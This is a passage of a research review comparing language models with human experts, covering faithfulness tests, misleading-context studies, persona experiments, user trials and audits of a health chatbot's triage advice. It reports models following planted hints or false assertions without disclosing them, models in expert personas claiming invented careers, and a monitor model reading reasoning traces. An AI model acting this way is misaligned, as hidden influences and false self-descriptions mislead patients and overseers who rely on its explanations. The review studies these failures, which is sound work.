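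Models learn mainly from text, but that doesn't mean they learn only style. A program will predict the next word of a case report better if it has picked up which diseases cause which symptoms, and we can't tell from the training method alone what a model has picked up. The paper's claim that models can't register uncertainty and must always produce an answer is also too strong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose "uncertain" for about a third of the economists' survey statements, and Palmyra-Fin declined to answer 80% of the time when the evidence it needed was missing. Even if such replies are only phrases, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues believe, they are useful to the reader when they appear mostly in cases where evidence is missing.

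There is better evidence that an answer's form persuades people. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had five physicians and ten lay people rate three models' replies to 30 health questions from Reddit. The physicians saw clear differences between the models in accuracy and potential harm, while the lay people rated all three about equally well. The groups were small and used different rating scales, so this result is only suggestive. According to *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, GPT-4's answers to moral questions seemed better than undergraduates' because of their style. Factors other than fluency also sway people. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that labels naming an argument's source biased people's judgments of its logic more than they biased models' judgments.

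### Models and people as judges of news

The main experiment behind the idea of epistemia comes from Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025). *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* had six models classify 2,286 news websites as reliable or unreliable from the text of their homepages, and compared the results with the ratings of NewsGuard, a company whose reviewers apply fixed criteria. The models labelled 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard rates as unreliable correctly, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick also labelled about a third of the reliable ones unreliable.

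The models did nearly as well with only a site's web address as with its homepage. On a measure that penalises both missed sites and false alarms, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 out of 1 with the address alone and 0.86 with the homepage. It must have relied heavily on what it had learned about each site's reputation. This is the study's best evidence that models don't evaluate the content they are given. But Quattrociocchi himself lists expectations about the source among the things people use to judge a headline.

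Fifty lay people and agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash then followed the same procedure for a small group of Italian sites. The people's verdicts showed no meaningful agreement with NewsGuard's. The agents caught every unreliable site but rejected many reliable ones. Both groups ranked factual accuracy as the most important criterion. After that, the agents favoured transparency about ownership, as professional fact-checkers do, while the people gave more weight to surface features such as tone and writing style.

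Loru and colleagues suggest that the people emphasized accuracy because they deliberated, while the model did so because of learned associations between words. Their data can't establish this, because a person or a model can produce a sensible ranking of criteria without having used it.

### Do reliable results settle the matter?

A patient might reply that a correct diagnosis helps no matter what produced it. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials show they work. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) goes much further and argues from models' behaviour that they already have human-level intelligence.

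Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that different processes can produce the same behaviour. Pigeons have learned to tell photographs with people in them from those without, including photographs they had not seen before, but few would conclude that pigeons reason abstractly. The essay also cites medical models that stayed accurate when key inputs were missing and became unstable after small changes.

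This is a good reason to care about the process, but it is also an argument about results. An unsuitable process matters to the patient because it fails when conditions change, and testers can look for such failures directly by altering cases. If a model kept answering correctly however testers altered the cases, the objection would be much weaker.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc think epistemia does harm even when the answers are accurate, because readers stop evaluating what they read. But most patients can't evaluate a doctor's reasoning either, so they rely on licensing and other doctors to do it.

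The objection is strongest when the job includes giving reasons. A losing party needs a judge's actual reasons to appeal, so a correct verdict with invented reasons is still defective. People can fail this standard too, as the judges in Posner and Saran's war crimes experiment seem to have done.

### Deleting a reason, moving the answer, planting a hint

Outsiders test whether a commercial model's explanations are faithful by changing the input and checking whether the answer and the explanation change to match. If a model attributes its diagnosis to the patient's silver hair, removing that detail should affect the diagnosis. A faithful explanation should also mention the position of an option or a planted hint if either sways the answer.

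Afolabi and colleagues tried all three changes on 100 MedQA questions with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models of 2025. The models scored 92%, 86% and 89% on the unaltered questions.

For the deletion test, each model listed up to five reasons for each answer and supported each reason with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues interpret this as likely evidence that the stated reasons often weren't the real ones.

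That conclusion is hard to draw from this test, because a diagnosis can rest on several findings at once. One question describes a baby with repeated infections, pale skin, silver hair and abnormal white blood cells, which together point to Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disease. A doctor who had relied on all four findings would keep the diagnosis if one of them were blanked out. The test also deletes a fact from the question rather than a step from the written reasoning, so it can't show whether that step affected the answer.

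The deletions slightly lowered every model's overall accuracy, so they harmed more answers than they improved. The researchers report that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them, but they are comparing two rates with very different bases. For GPT-5, the rate of improvement covers the eight questions it had originally got wrong, and the rate of harm covers the 92 it had got right.

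To test the effect of answer position, the researchers showed the models three solved examples in which the correct option was always B, then asked questions whose correct option was not B. The models chose B only 1% to 2% of the time. None of their explanations mentioned position, but position had almost no influence on their answers.

The planted hint had a far larger effect. It was a single line, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." When the hint was wrong, Gemini followed it 85% of the time, Claude 80% and GPT-5 74%, and their accuracy fell to between 15% and 27%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while Gemini's and GPT-5's almost never did.

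Following the hint is partly excusable, since a hint presented as the correct answer looks as if it came from whoever set the exam. The explanations are harder to excuse, because a reader would see medical reasons for a wrong answer and no sign that a hint had decided it. Mentioning the hint also didn't stop Claude from following it.

### One misleading sentence

A doctor's software might give a model an old note that contains a mistaken diagnosis. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) studied this risk by adding one false sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. In one version, the sentence gave invented clinical evidence for a wrong option; in another, it only asserted that the option was correct. The table shows how often three reasoning models chose that wrong option. The last column comes from a subset of 1,153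 questions.

| Model | Planted answer after invented evidence | Planted answer after bare assertion | Responses that didn't mention the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 87% |

The bare assertion misled all three models more than the invented evidence did, perhaps because a model can check a clinical claim against its medical knowledge but has nothing to check in a bare assertion. An assertion from an authority raised GPT-5.4's rate of giving the planted answer by 71 percentage points, while one from a patient raised it by only 4 points.

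A response can leave out the planted sentence and still be faithful if that sentence didn't affect the answer. Only 2% of the GPT-5.4 responses that didn't mention the invented evidence gave the planted answer, so the model had mostly disregarded the evidence in those cases. When the planted sentence was a bare assertion, 61% of the responses that didn't mention it gave the planted answer. Since 87% of responses didn't mention the assertion, GPT-5.4 followed it without disclosing it in about 53% of all bare-assertion cases.

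The two open models also show their reasoning traces, the working they write before a final response. Across both types of planted sentence, 81% to 98% of the traces mentioned the sentence, a much higher share than for the final responses. Companies generally withhold the full traces of leading closed models, so a hospital that rents one can't read the text most likely to mention such a sentence.

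Linzmayer and Elhadad also tested whether the written reasoning contributes to the answer. They took 40 traces in which the smallest model had reached the planted answer without mentioning the planted sentence. They cut each trace off at various points, attached the beginning to the same question without the planted sentence, and let the model finish. If it still reached the planted answer, the planted sentence's influence must have come through the text of the trace.

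With invented evidence, the planted answer became more likely than not about a third of the way through the trace, compared with nearly three-quarters of the way through with a bare assertion. The written steps therefore helped produce the answer, but they left out what had steered them. This differs from inventing the steps afterwards, and a reader who checked only whether each step led to the next could miss it. The result comes from one small model and from traces the researchers selected. The later rise after an assertion might also be normal, because reasoning often settles on an answer near the end. Hwang and colleagues recorded internal activity under different framings, which offers a more direct view, but this too requires an open model.

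A second model can read the traces and flag suspicious ones. Given a description of what to look for, GPT-4.1-mini caught 78% of the gpt-oss-120b answers that the planted sentence had corrupted, and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones. When it read the responses instead of the traces, it caught at most 32% for any of the three models. It would probably catch less than 78% on new data, because the researchers wrote the description after studying the same cases. Without the description, it caught 46%.

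Even at the higher rate, the monitor would raise many false alarms if corruption were rare. If 100 of 10,000 answers were corrupted, it would catch 78 of them and wrongly flag 495 others.

### Answering without the question

If a model can answer a multiple-choice question from the options alone, its explanation of how it solved the full question looks doubtful. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options from three general tests, ranging from school science to graduate subjects. All the models scored well above chance. For example, GPT-5 got 55.7% on school science, where guessing would get about 25%.

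Some of this success comes from badly written options. One question asked which item best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine, but only because it was the one item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, Gemini no longer found the answer.

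More often, the models used knowledge. Balepur and colleagues read 180 traces from the school science test and found models recalling facts, ruling out false options and working out what the missing question must have been. One trace rejected an option because spiders don't eat grass and rabbits don't eat mice. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time if it then answered correctly, and 9% of the time if it answered wrongly.

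These findings don't rule out memorization, because a model could more easily reconstruct a question it had seen in training. They also depend on the traces accurately describing the model's strategy. There is some evidence that they do, because the models mentioned cues that the researchers had planted among the options, such as duplicates.

A model that can answer correctly from the options alone may still use the question when it has it. Scores on the school and college tests were much higher with the question included. On the graduate test, though, three models that answered without reasoning scored about the same with or without the question, so the options may explain much of their normal score.

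### Telling a model that it is an expert

Developers can make a model sound more like an expert, without changing what it knows, by assigning it a role in the system prompt. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, gave 16 open models the role of a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a small business owner or a classical musician, and asked each how it had acquired its knowledge. Without a role, the models acknowledged being an AI in more than 99% of their answers. In their first answers, they did so 35.4% of the time as financial advisers and 3.8% of the time as neurosurgeons. One model in the neurosurgeon role described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations over 25 years.

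The models were partly following instructions, since the prompt assigned the neurosurgeon 25 years of experience and the question wasn't about whether it was an AI. The gap between the two professions may also come from the wording. The prompts described the neurosurgeon as renowned, with experience at top medical centres, but described the adviser only as having helped hundreds of clients.

In a separate experiment with the neurosurgeon role, Diep added the sentence "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly." Across four questions, this raised the rate at which the models disclosed that they were AI from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. The models could therefore describe themselves accurately while keeping the role, but they usually needed a specific instruction to do so.

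This is the clearest case of a model sounding like an expert without gaining expertise, because the career is fictional and the role gives the model no new medical knowledge. Diep didn't measure whether the role changed the accuracy of medical answers. The role might improve them by affecting which knowledge the model uses, or it might make them worse. A developer would have to run the same questions with and without the role to find out whether it raises accuracy.

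### Grading the steps

Researchers can also grade the written reasoning, as a medical school might grade a student's. This would reveal a model that names the right disease but never considers the dangerous alternatives. Agha, Jalil and colleagues (2026) review earlier attempts in *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In one, 21 models usually got the final diagnosis right but were weaker at listing alternatives and handling uncertainty. In another, which covered 1,453 cases, models often skipped critical steps.

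Each of these studies used its own scoring guide, so their results are hard to compare. Agha and colleagues propose a common guide, REACT-AI. It divides clinical reasoning into 13 parts and describes what each part looks like at each level, so that raters match what they read to a description instead of giving a general impression.

The plan is to test six leading models, each with and without extended reasoning, on five invented urgent-care cases. Medical students have already answered the same cases, and a panel of clinicians will do so. Human raters will score all the answers without knowing who or what wrote them, and model graders will score them in parallel. No model will grade answers from its own family, because models tend to score those answers higher. If the model graders agree well enough with the human raters, the model graders alone will score 3,600 answers to 100 further cases.

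Agha and colleagues state that REACT-AI measures the quality of the written reasoning, not its faithfulness. A model that followed a planted hint and then wrote a careful argument for it could still earn credit for the argument. A tester who wanted to measure both would have to grade the reasoning and also plant hints.

For two of the six companies, the plan also compares different models, GPT-5.5 against o3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against R1. The reasoning models are from 2025 and the standard ones are newer, so the comparison will mix the effect of reasoning with about a year of general progress. The agreement score required of the model graders, at least 0.60 where 1 is perfect agreement, may also be hard to reach. Human raters reached 0.56 with the original version of the tool, which was designed for people. The researchers expect results in winter 2027.

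## Experiments with human experts and with people using a model

Human experts also change their answers when the wording changes, and two experts given the same file often disagree. A hospital or court considering a model needs to know how often both happen, because the alternative is usually a person. It also needs to know how well the model works when people use it, since most patients, lawyers and analysts read a model's answer and then decide for themselves.

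### Lives saved and lives lost

In the best-known framing experiment, reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), students chose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one, and 72% chose the first. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The outcomes were the same, but only 22% of this group chose the first.

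Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university staff and physicians. In 2014 the Many Labs project, which repeated well-known psychology experiments at dozens of sites, reproduced the effect at about half its original size.

In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil, Pauker and Sox asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with various chronic conditions to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery offered a better chance of being alive after five years but carried a risk of dying straight away. All three groups found surgery more attractive when the figures were framed as the chance of living than as the chance of dying. Kahneman reports in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that 84% of the physicians chose surgery when given the chance of living and 50% when given the chance of dying.

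Talk of deaths made the students gamble and made the physicians avoid the riskier treatment, but the two groups faced different choices. The students compared a certain loss with a gamble, whereas the physicians judged how attractive one risky treatment looked. The models tested by Zhang and colleagues faced a choice more like the physicians', and they too became more cautious when the wording emphasised failure.

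The size of the effect is harder to compare between people and models. Each person in the human experiments saw only one wording, so the results show the net shift between groups, in which changes in opposite directions cancel out. A model's flip rate counts every change, so a 34-point shift among physicians isn't directly comparable to a flip rate of 34%.

### Random numbers and prison sentences

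Anchoring is people's tendency to move their estimates towards a number they have just considered. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes two experiments by Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack that tested whether this happens even when the number is meaningless. Participants read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, said whether it was too low, too high or about right, and chose a sentence.

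In the first experiment, judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience knew from the instructions that the sentencing demand was a random number. They still gave longer sentences after seeing the higher demand. In the second experiment, junior lawyers threw dice to set the demand, and the researchers had loaded the dice. Although 79% of the lawyers said the number was irrelevant to their decision, it affected their sentences too. According to Kahneman's book, those who threw a nine gave an average sentence of eight months, and those who threw a three gave an average of five months.

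Kahneman and Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, describe the people who threw the dice as judges, but Englich's own account identifies them as junior lawyers. The experienced judges and prosecutors were only told that the number was random, and some may not have believed it.

Rachlinski and colleagues also suspect that the dice were strange enough to stop people taking the task seriously. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, object that no real judge has to say whether an irrelevant number is too high or too low, and that in earlier research the effect could disappear when nobody asked this question. They left the question out of their own experiment and gave 475 German law students a manslaughter file with sentencing demands from both sides. Both demands influenced the sentences, whichever came first. This design is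 closer to a real trial but gives weaker evidence of a bias, because a lawyer's demand may contain information about how serious the case is.

Experiments with American judges are more realistic than the dice experiment. In one that Rachlinski and colleagues describe, federal magistrate judges awarded an injured plaintiff $1,249,000 on average. Other judges first had to rule on a baseless motion claiming that the case was worth less than $75,000. Nearly all of them rejected the motion, but they then awarded an average of only $882,000. In another experiment, a plaintiff in a discrimination case mentioned a similar case on a television court show. The judges' median award was $6,250 when she didn't give the amount awarded on the show, and $50,000 when she said it was $415,300. Judges also gave shorter sentences when asked to set them in months than in years, which resembles the effect of answer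 format on models.

Anchoring has replicated better than many findings in psychology. According to Imhoff and Nickolaus, a large replication effort found effects two to three times as large as the originals. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which combines 2,601 results, finds a large effect even after allowing for extensive publication bias (the tendency of journals to publish positive results). The effect was smaller or absent when people only saw a number in passing. FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records a failure to reproduce the related claim that numbers shown too briefly to notice also act as anchors.

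Whether expertise protects people from anchoring is less settled. Englich reports that experienced judges were as biased as junior lawyers but felt more certain. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants. Seeing an anchor, rather than none, moved decisions by 0.58 standard deviations on average, a medium-sized effect that publication bias may have inflated. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that legal expertise and the relevance of the anchor number influence the effect.

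### Colleagues who disagree

Experts also differ when nobody has tried to influence them. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a test in which an insurance company's underwriters set premiums for the same realistic cases. The measure of disagreement was the difference between two underwriters' premiums divided by the average of the two. Executives expected a typical difference of about 10%, but the median was 55%, equivalent to one premium of $9,500 and another of $16,700.

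High and low premiums don't cancel out, because the company loses the customer when the premium is too high and loses money when it is too low. The book doesn't name the company, and results from one firm don't show how much underwriters vary elsewhere. The research that Englich describes found similar variation in law, where participants given the same file on a shoplifting case reached decisions ranging from acquittal to fifteen months in prison.

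Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied the successful intuitions of firefighters and nurses, agree on two conditions for trusting expert intuition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with good feedback. They also agree that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

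A nurse on a newborn ward can learn to recognise an infection early, because the signs are fairly regular and she soon finds out whether she was right. A stock picker gets plenty of feedback but learns little from it, because prices are too unpredictable. A judge gets almost no feedback on sentencing, since nothing that happens later shows that eight months was correct and five was not. This may be part of why a random number can so easily influence the length of a judge's sentence.

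The same conditions help in thinking about models. A reasoning model receives a great deal of feedback in training, but mostly on problems with checkable answers, and it ordinarily receives none on what happened to a patient it advised. Its training therefore prepares it best for tasks that resemble an exam.

### One error in many cases

Given how much people vary, a somewhat inconsistent model could still be an improvement. But two sources of advice with the same expected error rate can carry very different risks. Suppose 100 doctors each see ten patients with an unusual form of an illness, and each patient has an independent 5% chance of a wrong diagnosis. About 50 of the 1,000 patients will be misdiagnosed, and the number will nearly always be between 35 and 65. Now suppose one model sees all 1,000 patients and has a 5% chance of always misreading this form of the illness. The expected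 number of errors is still 50, but the actual number will be zero or 1,000.

A second opinion is also less useful when it shares the errors of the first. A second doctor has a good chance of correcting the first doctor's mistake, but a patient who asks the same model again may get the same mistake. Switching to a different model helps only partly, since Gürdal and Torul found that two models gave the same answer to economic questions much more often than two economists did. Averaging four underwriters' premiums halves the random scatter of a single premium, but averaging four runs of one model doesn't remove an error that all four contain.

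Shared errors have an advantage too, because a developer can correct them for every user at once, whereas a hospital has to retrain its doctors one by one.

People and models also differ less sharply than the example suggests. Framing and anchoring move most people in the same direction, so a misleading brochure could mislead thousands of patients and their doctors. And some of a model's error varies from user to user, because users word their questions differently. The share of error common to all cases is what matters for a particular use.

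### The public with a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how ordinary people make medical decisions using a model. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant played the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student who develops a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and list the medical conditions that had influenced their choice.

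Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios before, listed the plausible conditions. A participant's list counted as correct if it included at least one of these conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 responses.

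The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, 60 times each. The table compares the results with the models' responses in conversation with participants.

| Model | Full scenario: right level of care | Full scenario: named a relevant condition | Conversation: named a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
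| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The participants' own final answers were much worse. In every group that used a model, fewer than 34.5% of responses listed a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% chose the right level of care. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the responses from model users named a relevant condition, those odds would mean that about 47% of the control group's responses did. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

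### Where the information went

When given the full scenarios, the three models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time on average. In conversation with participants, they did so about 69% of the time, and at most 34% of the participants' final answers included one. The second drop, from what the models named to what the participants answered, was at least as large as the first.

To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited what the model was likely to discuss.

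The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more details. In two others, it focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain, in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

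Participants then had to decide which suggestions to believe. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' lists. In participants' final answers, 38.7% of the conditions were on the lists. Choosing at random from the models' suggestions would have worked nearly as well, so participants' judgment filtered out very few of the errors. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". A few people steered a conversation away from a mistake.

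The drop from 95 to 34 probably overstates how much the conversation hurt performance. A model that receives the full scenario and an instruction to name conditions can list several, and a longer list is more likely to include a relevant one. Participants listed only 1.33 on average, and had little reason to list more for a payment of £2.25. The comparison with the control group is stronger evidence that access to these models didn't help, because everyone in the trial had the same task and pay.

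The test of the models alone was also easier than it looks, because the doctors who wrote the scenarios had already decided which symptoms to include. Real patients have to decide what to mention without medical training, and a doctor helps them by asking questions. A model that questioned patients well might recover much of the loss.

The participants weren't ill, and someone with a frightening headache might describe it more or less carefully than someone who has read about one. All three models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether people using them will do better too.

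### What simulated users leave out

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a second model to play the user. Laban and colleagues had the second model supply facts one at a time, and Manoranjan and colleagues had theirs play patients who insisted on a diagnosis. Bean and colleagues tested how well this substitute works by repeating their trial with simulated patients in 300 conversations.

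The simulated patients did better than the real ones, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right level of care 57.3% of the time. They also varied much less than real people given the same scenario and model. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one.

The simulation also poorly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult. When simulated patients chose the right level of care in a scenario, real people were only slightly more likely to do so, and for naming conditions there was no relationship. These estimates are very imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model. Simulated patients instructed to be forgetful or vague might also have matched real people more closely. But a developer who had tested only with this simulation would have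 expected far better results than real users got.

Exam questions were no better as a substitute for testing with people. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions on the conditions in their scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave a correct answer in the matching scenario.

### Doctors with a model

Doctors know which symptoms matter, so they should lose less information than the public when they use a model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 US physicians difficult cases and let half of them use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't use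 it.

That gap shows how review can fail. Suppose a model is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a doctor who sees its answers is right in 76. Even if the doctor caught none of the model's ten errors, they must have rejected or overlooked 14 correct answers. If they caught five of the errors, they must have rejected or overlooked 19. Goh and colleagues graded reasoning with a scoring guide instead of counting right answers, so the arithmetic doesn't apply exactly, but the physicians clearly didn't make full use of GPT-4. This may be partly because they were less skilled at using it. The researchers wrote a careful prompt for the model working alone, while the physicians had no special training.

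Later trials found a benefit. In 2025 the same group reported that GPT-4 raised the scores of 92 physicians by about 6.5 percentage points on cases about treating and managing patients, though physicians who used it took about two minutes longer per case. In the trial by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 also helped doctors, but they still did worse than the leading models.

All these trials used written cases, in which the model had the same information as the doctor. On a ward, the doctor can also see the patient, and may overrule the model for a reason that isn't in the file. The trials therefore don't show that doctors should simply accept what a model says.

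### Law students and consultants

In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues had law students complete six tasks, such as drafting a persuasive letter and analysing a complaint. The students used no AI, OpenAI's o1-preview, or Vincent AI, a legal product that looks up sources before it answers. Both tools improved the quality of the work overall and made the students considerably more productive. On the tasks where the gain was statistically significant, o1-preview raised productivity by 34% to 140%.

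The trial also gives some evidence on how well people review AI output, because the students were responsible for what they submitted. Those who used o1-preview produced deeper analysis but submitted some invented material they had not caught. Those who used Vincent AI, which looks up real sources, submitted about as much invented material as students without AI. Looking up sources seems to have prevented errors that the students' own checking missed. Practising lawyers might check more carefully, since a court can penalise them for citing a case that doesn't exist, but they have less time.

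The large trial closest to financial analysis involved consultants. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 employees of Boston Consulting Group, some of whom had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using interviews with staff and a spreadsheet of financial data. The researchers designed the task so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. The spreadsheet seemed to support one answer, but details in the interviews pointed to another.

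About 84% of the consultants without AI reached the correct recommendation, compared with about 70% of those who could use GPT-4 and about 60% of those who had also received a short training session on using it. GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model might well solve this task. But the trial tests human review better than the others do, because the researchers knew in advance that the model was likely to be wrong. The consultants had the evidence they needed to catch the error, and most of those without AI reached the right answer from the same material.

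## Records of products in use

In the trials described so far, researchers wrote the cases and set up the model that people used. In a health app, a company combines a model with hidden instructions, search tools and safety messages. The company can change any of these without notice, so a test of the model alone may not show how the app behaves.

In an audit, researchers ask a product questions through the interface customers use. In a deployment study, they follow the product in ordinary work and measure whether errors fall or patients recover. Incident records, such as court decisions about invented citations, describe failures that someone noticed. They can include rare failures that no tester thought to look for, and often describe the consequences.

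The main weakness of incident records is that they often don't show how many times a product was used. Fifty complaints about a tax chatbot would be one for every 20 answers if it had answered 1,000 questions, but one for every 100,000 if it had answered five million. Errors that users never discover also go unreported. Auditors know how many questions they asked, but they chose those questions, so their failure rates apply only to questions of that kind.

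### ChatGPT Health and the emergency department

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service for health questions within ChatGPT, in January 2026. That month, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested its advice on how urgently patients need care. They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests. Three physicians set the correct level of care for each of the 60 cases, and in half of them accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

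Each case had 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and gender, added an obstacle to getting care, or mentioned that relatives had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally have asked a question first. The table covers the 480 responses to cases with a single correct level.

| Correct advice | Right | Too little care | Too much care |
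|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The 51.6% failure rate comes from 64 responses about only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In another set of unmistakable emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta), ChatGPT Health gave the right advice all 128 times. It had trouble with patients who were getting worse but did not yet look desperately ill, so 51.6% is not its failure rate for emergencies in general.

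One asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. The patient also had low oxygen and raised carbon dioxide, which Ramaswamy and colleagues say point to impending respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health usually advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, often because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

The remark about relatives affected recommendations in the borderline cases, where two levels were acceptable. The recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses with the remark (32 responses) and 3.3% without it (8 responses). Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* reports that the shift was towards less urgent care. The study's odds ratio of 11.7 comes from a statistical model that compares answers within each case, and does not mean that a shift was 11.7 times as likely with the remark.

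Nearly all of these answers were still acceptable, because only about three of the 480 responses to borderline cases recommended less care than the physicians allowed. In clear cases where the patient needed a doctor within two days, the remark had no significant effect. The remark made the product less consistent, but this test doesn't show that it made the advice more dangerous.

The study also covered the banner that ChatGPT Health shows to users in crisis, which a test of the bare model would miss. The banner appeared in only 41 of 224 responses to messages about suicidal thoughts. In one scenario, where the patient had already identified a method, it appeared all 16 times when the message contained only symptoms and history, and never when the message also contained test results. This is an especially clear failure because blood tests don't make a suicidal patient safer.

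### Did the answer format cause the failures?

Fraile Navarro and two colleagues replied in March 2026 that the test's format, not the models' ability, caused the failures. They have since narrowed this claim. The current version, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), reports two experiments with different results.

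The first supported the original reply. The researchers wrote their own asthma case and ran it 25 times per model in each format. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care four times when it had to choose a letter and all 25 times when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from zero to 25. Two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

The second experiment used the cases from the original study, and its results went in the opposite direction. With the original prompt, six models recommended too little care in 17% of responses to the four emergency cases. The rate rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the messages in a patient's words and let the models answer freely. It was 21% when they used the same rewritten messages but asked for a single letter in reply.

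The marking may account for much of the 50%. Typical answers told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. Two of the six models also marked the answers. They had to convert this advice into a single letter, and selected the one for "within 24–48 hours". A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers thought 24–48 hours was appropriate for the asthma patient without measurements, so the answer key is also open to dispute.

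However, the format is unlikely to explain everything. In the asthma case with measurements, the six models recommended emergency care in all 12 responses to the original prompt, while ChatGPT Health did so in three of 16. The comparison is rough, because ChatGPT Health also received the variants with remarks about relatives and obstacles to care. But it had to answer in the same format, so the product itself probably explains the difference. According to the original study's log, it ran on GPT-5 mini, a small model.

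Neither study gave the models replies to their questions, although 37% of the free-form answers contained a question for the patient. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call a test with scripted replies the most important missing experiment.

### Chatbots and health misinformation

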